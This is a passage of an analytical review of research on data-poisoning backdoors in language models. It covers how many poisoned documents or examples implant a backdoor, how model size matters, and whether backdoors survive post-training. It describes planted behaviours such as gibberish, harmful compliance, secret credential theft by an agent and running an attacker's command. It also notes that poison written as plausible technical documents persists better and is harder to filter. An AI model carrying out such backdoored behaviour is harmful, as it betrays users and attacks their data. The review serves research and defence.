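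The third limit is that the behaviours tested were simple. Gibberish may be about the easiest thing to teach a model, since any failure to write sensibly will do, and switching to German isn't much harder for a model that already knows some German. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents. According to Anthropic's post, as quoted by Birchtree, earlier work had already found it harder to plant insecure code or a way around safety training. A backdoored agent would have to carry out several steps correctly to search for private data and send it to an attacker, and the 250-document result is very little evidence of how many poisoned documents that would take.

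Finally, the models people use have gone through post-training, but the gibberish experiment tested only the base model. However, the team put the poisoned Pythia model through a small simulation of alignment training, which nearly removed its backdoor.

Hu and colleagues partly tested a harder behaviour, getting an agent to run an attacker's command. They used 250 poisoned documents in five runs, with models of up to 4 billion parameters trained on roughly Chinchilla-optimal corpora, and none of the finished agents ran the command. They measured success only after post-training, so the backdoor may never have formed, or post-training may have removed it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that poisoning in pretraining takes a constant number of documents, but it is a good reason not to assume that 250 are enough for a working attack on an agent.

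The same experiments also fit poorly with the idea that the poisoning rate determines success. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor appeared on 0.6% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 20.8% in one with 1.7 billion, counting a prompt if any of 32 responses showed it. The larger model had the lower poisoning rate, 0.025% of tokens against 0.07%. Each figure comes from a single run, which limits the support they give to the view that larger models are more susceptible. When the team trained the larger model three times on a different corpus with about ten times as many poisoned documents, the results ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. With that much variation between runs, the comparison can't establish how model size and the number of poisoned documents interact.

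Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus includes more of the web while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays the same. This is plausible for a developer who collects more pages. But developers also enlarge a training run by repeating the pages they rate most highly, as the Olmo team did up to seven times. Repetition gives an attacker no new places to plant text, although it could multiply the effect of any planted page that scored well. Random tokens would be unlikely to score well, so an attacker would probably need a behaviour that fluent documents can teach. The number of documents this takes may well be different from 250.

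## How many poisoned examples fine-tuning takes

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean pretraining text only fourfold for a given model size, because every run meant training from scratch. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, so they could vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold on a single model. Their fine-tuning runs are therefore the better test of whether clean data dilutes poison.

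### A hundredfold range of clean data

The team started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions and refused most harmful requests. The backdoor made it comply with a harmful request when the trigger was present. Each fine-tuning set contained harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a compliant answer. The sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model trained on each example once, and the team repeated each setting five times.

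Success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The team summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the set and β is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The exponent shrinks quickly as β grows, so the size of the set soon makes little difference. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000, so the attacker needs only three or four more examples for a hundred times as much data. For a set as large as Olmo 3 Think's 2.27 million examples, the formula would give about 35, though that set is more than twenty times the size of any in the experiment.

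The small difference between the levels is more reliable than the levels themselves. The formula has a maximum of 86%, but one model that the team examined closely, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered requests. The same model refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of harmful requests containing a string similar to the trigger.

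GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They couldn't tell why, since OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the English-to-German backdoor from their Pythia experiments. With sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. (Their fitted formula for these runs puts the figure at 32 to 37, which is another reason not to take such formulas literally.)

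As with the pretraining results, we can use these figures to bound the exponent k, which would be 1 if the attacker needed a fixed share of the data. Here k is at most ln(90/50)/ln 100, or about 0.13. This bound is based on only two or three runs for most settings, and often a single run at 100,000 examples.

The hundredfold range also applies only to the number of harmless instructions. Each set had exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the larger sets had no more refusals than the smaller ones. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer added thousands of refusals.

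### Order and learning rate

The counts above are for poison scattered at random through the training set. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end, 100 examples still worked but 20 did not. They report that 20 were enough at the start of a run, but they also describe poison at the start as mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that follow gradually weaken the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero.

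The number of clean examples before the poison also mattered. When the poison came at the end of the dataset, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 than in a set of 10,000. The team had no good explanation for this, and in their Pythia runs the amount of earlier clean text hardly mattered. The result is an exception to the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters, but most developers shuffle their data, which returns the attacker to the case where the poison is placed at random.

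The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the fine-tuning set. With 1,000 examples and the German backdoor, raising the learning-rate setting in OpenAI's service from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. When the team lowered the rate steadily during a run, scattered poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end mostly failed because the updates had become too small. Fifty poisoned examples might therefore be enough with one developer's settings but too few with another's, even if both use the same data.

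### Earlier experiments and model size

Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that about 100 poisoned examples could change how a model treats a chosen phrase. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an older language model from Google, on ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, a 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase as positive, on thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the error rate was lower, at 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

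These models went through the data ten times, so they saw the 100 poisoned examples a thousand times in all. After two passes, the success rate was only 21.4%. Llama saw each poisoned example only once in the later experiments, so the gap between its count of about 30 and Wan and colleagues' 100 is larger than it looks. Wan and colleagues also kept the clean data fixed while they added poison, so the number and the proportion of poisoned examples rose together, and we can't tell from their results which one mattered.

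A second attack was meant to make the model fail at any task whose input mentioned the phrase. Its effect depended on how many training tasks contained poisoned examples. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poisoned examples into two tasks, scores on inputs with the phrase fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for a model with no poison. When they spread the 756 over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work on any task apparently needs to poison a variety of training tasks as well as a large number of examples.

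The two attacks gave opposite results for model size. The 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as likely as the 770-million-parameter one to misread the phrase, but in the second attack the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, lost fewer points than the smallest.

Bowen and colleagues tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples contained harmful answers, politically slanted answers, or insecure code that the model was meant to write only in a certain year. Larger models generally picked up more of the harmful and slanted behaviour. The effect was modest for harmful answers. If the regression uses natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in model size raised the score by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

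The insecure code was the only backdoor. Larger models again tended to be more susceptible to it, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes). The Gemma 2 family seems to show the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible. Excluding it makes nearly all of the results significant, but this is weak support for the overall trend because the researchers already knew that Gemma 2 disagreed when they excluded it. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

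Li and colleagues ran their own tests of fine-tuning attacks for their survey and found that success varied a lot between models and did not rise steadily with size. Larger models probably learn some bad behaviour from fewer examples, but the effect is too irregular to predict how many poisoned examples a particular model needs.

### Simple and complex behaviours

Some backdoors take few examples because the model can already do what the attacker wants. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired harmful requests containing a trigger with a single word of agreement, so the training data contained no harmful answers. They used 5 to 250 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000, with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

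The models began to agree to nearly every request that contained the trigger once they were trained on between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. With about 50 or more, they usually also gave a harmful answer, in up to about 80% of tests. They must have been able to write those answers already, and the poison only taught them when to stop refusing. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to agree after about the same number of examples, but it stopped there and added nothing harmful.

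When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data, they needed about 150 poisoned examples to teach the models to agree reliably. The smaller Llama's rate of harmful answers then reached only about 20%.

Backdoors in agents seem to take far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to carry out software tasks and secretly send the user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached a certain year. They did 161 training runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the model sent the credentials in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000.

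That threshold is high partly because the standard for success is strict. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, and a 23% chance of stealing credentials on each request would satisfy most attackers. The trigger may also have made the backdoor harder to learn. The clean conversations had dates too, so the model had to learn which year mattered, whereas an odd string stands out by itself. Still, most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested also failed to learn a year-triggered backdoor from up to 100 examples, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at 100.

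Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, so adding clean data offers no protection. Their evidence is weaker than Souly and colleagues', because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold and at least 19% of the examples were poisoned in every successful run. This limitation hardly matters in their own scenario, where the attacker trains and publishes the model and can use as much poison as he likes. But applying their conclusion to an outsider who slips a thousand poisoned conversations into a developer's set of two million requires extrapolating beyond those runs.

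### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean examples can also make a backdoor more precise by showing the model when not to misbehave. In the *SilentCall* experiments, 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones produced a model that misbehaved in at most 2% of tests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 successful runs with more poisoned conversations than clean ones did so.

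Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that in some cases the backdoor hardly formed without clean data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for users with a certain first name. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it contained another name.

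Longer training didn't explain this, since training on the poison alone for the same number of updates had no effect. Twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4% German. Replacing the clean lists with unrelated instructions produced 0% German.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is fairly intuitive. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists have the task without the German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple regression model, where the strength of the backdoor is

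L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a backdoor strength of 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, the same clean data gives 25%. The number of poisoned examples limits how strong the backdoor can become, and matching clean data brings it closer to that limit.

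The actual models needed a minimum number of poisoned examples too. Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones, and a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, needed a few thousand in a set of 30,000. Clean data also helped only up to a point. Once an average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding more clean lists weakened the backdoor again.

Number lists that never show the planted behaviour are an unusual kind of poison, so these counts are a poor guide to ordinary attacks. The role of contrast is more likely to carry over. Souly and colleagues included one refusal for each poisoned example, as did Tan and colleagues in their main experiments, so the models always had a contrast to learn from. The low thresholds they found may depend on that contrast. For the same reason, a developer who responds to the threat by adding more refusals could conceivably make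 the trigger easier to learn.

### Comparing the counts with pretraining

The table gives the approximate number of poisoned examples at which each attack began to work well. The success rates appear to be based on one response per test.

| Study | Model | Planted behaviour | Examples in the training set | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | T5, 3 billion parameters | Reads a phrase as positive | About 5,000 | 100, for 93% success |
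| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complies with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 | 30 to 34, for 80% (fitted formula) |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switches to German | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90, for 80% |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | Agrees to harmful requests, then often answers them | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 50, for up to 80% harmful answers |
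| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Secretly sends credentials | About 800 to 6,400 | 750 to 1,000, for 90% |

The gibberish backdoor in pretraining, which worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, falls in the middle of this range. Comparing just two rows would not mean much, because fine-tuning could appear to take a fifth as many examples as pretraining or four times as many, depending on the rows chosen.

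Documents and examples are different units. The gibberish documents each contained 400 to 900 random tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly 160,000 tokens of the planted behaviour. The 50 poisoned examples in Tan and colleagues' study contained only 50 one-word answers. The fine-tuning attack therefore used a fifth as many poisoned items, but thousands of times fewer tokens of planted behaviour.

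Fine-tuning also starts from a more capable model. An instruction-tuned model can already follow requests and write fluent answers, so the poison only has to change when it does these things. A model being pretrained from scratch may be trained on some of the poison before it can write a sentence. This might not have mattered much when the poison taught the model to produce gibberish, but it could matter for almost any other behaviour.

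The German backdoor comes closest to a fair comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning because Souly and colleagues planted it at both stages. But they used Pythia for pretraining and GPT-3.5 Turbo for fine-tuning, with very different training settings. Each Pythia update averaged over 1,024 sequences, so a single poisoned sequence had little influence on it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they set the batch size to one, so each poisoned example got its own update. The learning rate alone changed the number of examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 4.5. That is about as large as the gap between the 50 to 90 examples needed in fine-tuning and the 250 documents needed in pretraining, so the gap could be entirely due to settings.

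The two stages can be compared by how the required number of poisoned examples changes as clean data grows, because the unit of poison cancels out. The upper bound on k is 0.13 for the German backdoor in fine-tuning and 0.24 for gibberish in pretraining. At both stages, the number of poisoned examples therefore matters far more than their share of the data, at least for simple backdoors and scattered poison. The evidence doesn't show that either stage needs fewer examples. Testing that would require planting the same backdoor in the same model at both stages, with poison of the same length and comparable training settings, which none of these studies did.

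The rule about counts may not cover all of post-training. The experiments in the table used supervised fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which no backdoor formed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. If that percentage held for Olmo 3 Think's 200,000 preference pairs, an attacker would need to poison about 10,000 of them.

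## Whether pretraining poison survives later training

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. Midtraining and post-training change the same parameters that hold any planted behaviour. An attacker who posted text on the web can't influence these later steps and usually doesn't know what they contain.

Poison in the fine-tuning data is followed by less training than poison in the pretraining data. A poisoned example answer also resembles the conversations the finished model will have, whereas behaviour learned from a web page has to carry over to a chat or an agent's session. A pretraining attack can therefore fail in two ways. Later training may erase what the model learned, or the model may retain it but never apply it in the new format.

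Fine-tuning poison can fade too, if the developer goes on to preference training or a customer fine-tunes the model again. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that further training on clean data almost completely removed simple backdoors from two small models, leaving a success rate of 0% in one and under 5% in the other. Backdoors with specially optimised triggers lasted. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on poisoned reasoning examples for three passes and then on clean ones for three more, and the attack still worked. The models and attack goals differed too much to show why some attacks lasted and others didn't, but poison added late in training doesn't always persist.

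### Four planted behaviours in finished chatbots

Zhang, Rando and colleagues say they were the first to test whether poison from pretraining reaches the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then fine-tuned every model on clean example answers, some chosen for helpfulness and some for safety, and applied direct preference optimization using data from the same sources.

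The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Because an outsider wouldn't know the developer's chat format, the team wrote them in the formats of five other models. The team called an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after both steps of post-training. Three of the four attacks met this lenient standard.

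| Planted behaviour | Trigger | How the team measured it | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100, as scored by another model | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the text of its prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt repeated, taking the best of several answers | Persisted, and beat a handwritten extraction attack in all but the smallest model |
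| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a classifier judged unsafe | No measurable effect |
| Favouring one product or a false fact | No | Whether the favoured answer was more probable than the alternative | Persisted for both products and facts |

One likely reason for the single failure is that safety training directly counteracts that attack. The developer's examples teach the model to refuse harmful requests, whereas no ordinary example teaches it what to write after a meaningless string.

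But the trigger still affected the models. Those poisoned to answer harmful requests often responded to it with incoherent text, which the safety classifier didn't count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, having received only about 5% of the original Olmo models' pretraining. If so, part of the backdoor survived, and a stronger model might have answered the harmful requests. The result is therefore only weak evidence that safety training would remove such a backdoor from a commercial model.

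The team tried lower poison rates only for gibberish. A rate of 0.01% of tokens worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but the team did not report clear persistence at 0.0001%, the lowest rate they tried. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would make up roughly 0.0004% of this corpus, which is between the two lowest rates, so these results don't show whether an attack of that size would survive post-training.

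### Slow decay and quick removal

Further pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues planted the switch from English to German in Pythia with a success rate near 100%, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. How fast the success rate fell depended on how they had spread the poison across batches. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. With only three versions to compare, the team drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

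In another run, a checkpoint near the end of Pythia's training received five fully poisoned batches and then completed the original schedule on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates. At that rate, going from 100 clean updates to 1,000 would lower it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Such slow decay would help an attacker whose poison arrives early in a long run, but the curve covers fewer than 1,000 updates, and Pythia's full training run had 143,000.

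Training aimed at the planted behaviour removed it far more quickly. Souly and colleagues treated German as a stand-in for harmful output and fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell close to zero after 2,000 examples, in 250 updates. Training the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions beforehand made no real difference. They also tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the same backdoor in fine-tuning, and 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

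The content of later training seems to matter more than the amount. However, the developer in the simulation had an unrealistic advantage, because every example trained the model against the language the attacker had chosen. Developers have a similar advantage against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since they know they want refusals, but not against a backdoor whose behaviour they haven't thought of. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training.

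### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning in *Sleeper Agents*

Much of the worry about persistent backdoors goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, which survived standard safety training. The backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models.

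The researchers added those backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on what Zhang and colleagues describe as large amounts of malicious data. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a strong backdoor, but much weaker evidence that poison scattered across web pages would survive, because it may never produce a backdoor that strong.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

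Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour and a longer sequence of later training. They planted a command in their agents that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so a single command in the training data can serve different purposes after the model is released.

The team trained three models from scratch with the Qwen3 design, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each trained on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1%, and the team repeated each setting with three random seeds. All the post-training data was clean. The models first trained on about 128,500 example answers, half of them about terminal commands, plus some 15,000 chosen for safety. They then trained on 9,369 preference pairs, and finally by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

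With the ordinary-string trigger, the user's own request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of unusual characters inside a pasted ticket, log or chat message. The table gives the average success rate at the end of post-training, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 samples | Success in a single sample |
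|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0% to 1.7%) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5% to 25.7%) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2% to 61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0% to 3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0% to 0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0% to 1.1%) |
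| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2% to 4.0%) |

The average attack success rate rises with model size for both triggers, however success is counted, but individual runs don't always follow that order. With the ordinary string, one run of the smallest model had a higher rate than one run of the middle model. The firmest result is for the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, whose lowest rate was still higher than that of any run of the smaller models. An agent that runs an attacker's command on about half of triggered requests is a serious failure.

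Agents pretrained without poison never issued the command, and poisoned agents tested on the rare-string tasks without the trigger issued it in at most 0.06% of responses. The ordinary-string backdoor worked equally well with file paths that appeared nowhere in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a pattern and not just a list of paths. On normal tasks, the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones.

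The success rates changed little in the training stages after supervised fine-tuning. For the largest model with the ordinary string, the rate of success in at least one of 32 samples was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

Before fine-tuning, the rates had been much lower, at 30.2% and 0.4%. Clean examples can't have taught the model the attacker's command, so it must already have learned the association. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model didn't yet know the chat format used in the test, and that the backdoor became visible once fine-tuning taught it the format. This makes sense, but it means nobody can tell from these figures how much of the original association fine-tuning erased.

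The later steps also included little training that would make the model unlearn the command. The preference pairs were about safe answers in ordinary conversation, and there were only 200 reinforcement-learning tasks, compared with 105,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Think. A commercial developer's post-training might weaken the backdoor more, but it might equally have very little effect if none of the extra data involves the trigger or the command.

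### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration is an invented transcript in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The team spread the transcripts over 32 public chat formats and left out the one the finished agent would use. A declaration reads like an ordinary technical document, such as a maintenance guide or a note on a software change, and states as a fact that the trigger calls for the command.

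All the figures above are for declarations. Demonstrations at the same poison rate almost completely failed. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the rate of success in at least one of 32 samples was 3.2% for demonstrations and 92.7% for declarations. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%, respectively.

The team suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of responding, which clean conversations easily overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like knowledge. Clean examples show the agent how to use its tools without contradicting the false fact, and the agent can then apply that fact in a format it never saw in the poison. They took the idea from researchers who had given models new beliefs by training them on invented documents.

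The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that anything was overwritten. Demonstrations were already working poorly at the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the earlier tests are hard to interpret because of the format problem. The model may never have learned the behaviour properly from transcripts, or may have learned it only for the 32 formats it saw. The declarations were also more varied than the demonstrations, with 50 document styles against 20. Demonstrations can persist when the behaviour is easier. Zhang and colleagues used imitation chats in the wrong format for all four attacks, including the three that lasted.

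The comparison is unwelcome for developers, whatever the mechanism. A filter could look for chat transcripts on web pages, where they are somewhat out of place, but a false statement in a plausible technical document would be much harder to detect.

### Smaller doses, and the problem of count and rate

Hu and colleagues tested how little poison would work on an agent by lowering the dose for the 4-billion-parameter model, using declarations and the rare string. They did one run per dose.

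| Poison rate (share of tokens) | Poisoned documents | At least one of 32 samples | Single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 1.4% at the lowest dose is 14 of 1,000 prompts. In single samples, the agent issued the command about once in 1,400 responses. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor seems to have survived in this model. But the apparent improvement from 50,000 documents to 2,500 is a difference of six prompts, which the team attributed to noise. Another run with 2,500 documents might well show no effect.

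Each of these documents was about 200 tokens long, so the 2,500 together contained about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. Comparing the two studies by document count alone would overstate how much more poison the agent needed.

The experiment can't show whether persistence depends on the number of poisoned documents or on the poisoning rate. Models of all three sizes trained on the same corpus, so the number and the rate were the same for each. Lowering the dose reduced both. Separating them would require training models of one size on corpora of different sizes, with the same poisoned documents in each. The team trained some models on corpora of other sizes, but it also changed the model size and ran each setting once.

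Using one corpus for every model also meant that the smallest trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25, so the models differed in more than size. Halder and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to corrupted text changes as training continues. They measured general damage, not the persistence of a backdoor, but their result suggests that model size may not explain the whole rise from 13.1% to 92.7%.

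### A planted preference that faded in larger models

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included invented comments praising one company over a rival. They used three pairs of companies, and the poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety examples, without preference training or reinforcement learning.

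To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities the model gave to two completions that differed only in which company came out ahead. A neutral model would favour the attacker's company about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure at the 0.1% rate.

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share of the shift kept |
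|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, poison at this rate had about the same effect on every model. Afterwards, about 40% of that effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest.

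The same decline appeared whether the comments had "user" and "assistant" labels, question-and-answer labels or no labels. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the unlabelled comments had no remaining effect. The decline also appeared at the lower poison rates, although the largest model then kept somewhat more, 18% at the 0.01% rate and 21% at the 0.001% rate.

These effects are small, and the team tested only 20 new questions for each pair of companies, so a shift of 2.6 points amounts to fewer than two questions out of 60. The difference between 4% and 14% in the two largest models is not meaningful. The overall decline is more credible because it recurs across rates and formats, but its exact size is very uncertain.

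### Why the two trends might differ

The largest models in Graf and colleagues' study kept less of the planted preference than smaller models did. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training, but Graf and colleagues' result shows that this isn't true of poison in general.

The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues calculated how much of an effect survived fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues reported how often the finished agent misbehaved. A larger model could end up more dangerous because it forgot less or because it had learned more to begin with.

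The figures from the agent experiment fit the second possibility at least as well. With the ordinary string, the three models kept 92%, 93% and 101% of their success rate between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. With the rare string, they kept 68%, 59% and 80%. Larger models did not clearly keep more with either string, so almost all of the difference between the models was already there after supervised fine-tuning.

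The planted-preference results also contain a hint that larger models learn more from rare poison. At the 0.001% rate, the shift before fine-tuning rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. (The larger models also saw more poisoned text, because their corpora were bigger and the rate was the same.)

The choice between a single sample and 32 doesn't explain the conflict, because both success rates rise with size in the agent experiment. The use of probabilities might matter more. Comparing probabilities can reveal a shift too small to change what a model normally writes, while a success rate counts only the commands the agent produces. A two-point shift could be harmless in practice, and an equally small change in the probability of the attacker's command might never show up in 32 samples.

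Clean fine-tuning is also less likely to undo a backdoor than a preference between two companies. A backdoor is active only when its trigger appears, and clean fine-tuning data will hardly ever contain the trigger next to a harmless response. Chat examples that compare products fairly, however, could push the model back towards neutrality even if they never mention the two companies. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues planted much the same kind of preference in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it lasted through both steps of post-training with no clear relation to model size.

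The form of the poison may be the most important difference. Graf and colleagues used only 40 handwritten questions and answers in each experiment. At the 0.1% rate, the largest model's corpus had room for about a million comments of that length, so each must have appeared roughly 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of documents spread over 10,000 topics. Varied text probably teaches a model a general rule, while repetition may teach it to reproduce the same sentences in the setting where it saw them. A larger model could be better at keeping the two settings apart.

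The tests would have made such a difference look like forgetting, because Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison but tested the fine-tuned model in a chat format. Some of the preference that seemed lost may still be in the model without carrying over to chat. Demonstrations also did badly in the agent experiment, although the little success they had there was greatest in the largest model.

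Finally, the two studies barely overlap in model size. One tests models up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the other tests models from 0.6 billion to 4 billion. Persistence could conceivably fall with size among very small models and rise among larger ones, and neither study has enough models in the middle to rule this out.

Given these differences, the results don't contradict each other, but they don't support a general law either. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be "at least as severe" in commercial models, which are far larger, but they tested only three models of one design, the largest less than seven times the size of the smallest. The figures for planted preferences are no better a basis for reassurance, because they were measured at 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

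### An experiment that could decide

For a decisive test, researchers could train one family of models, from about 65 million parameters to well beyond 4 billion, on a corpus containing both a triggered command and an untriggered preference. For each behaviour, some models would be trained on documents that state it as a rule and others on equally varied documents that demonstrate it. All the models would then get the same post-training, with several seeds for each setting.

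If the preference faded as models grew but the command persisted, regardless of the form of the documents, the goal of the poisoning would explain the disagreement. If the trend reversed when the researchers switched from demonstrations to stated rules, the form of the poison would explain it. If both behaviours declined across small models and then rose across large ones, that would suggest model size as the explanation. The researchers would also need to vary the amount of clean text while keeping the model and the poisoned documents the same, to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

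This would take a lot of computing time, since each model in the agent experiment took between two and five days to pretrain on 8 or 16 processors. Researchers could run a much smaller test first. They could give base models like Hu and colleagues' a few harmless sample conversations, so that the models can follow the format, and then measure the probability of the attacker's command after the trigger. Repeating the measurement after fine-tuning would show whether the larger models forgot less during fine-tuning or had merely learned more during pretraining.

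## Which attack goals suit which stage

Whether a planted behaviour survives later training seems to depend partly on the attacker's goal. Most goals fall into six kinds: degrading a model's output, planting false facts, biasing its preferences between products or people, getting it to comply with requests it would normally refuse, inserting flaws in the code it writes, and making an agent take a harmful action.

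### What each stage teaches

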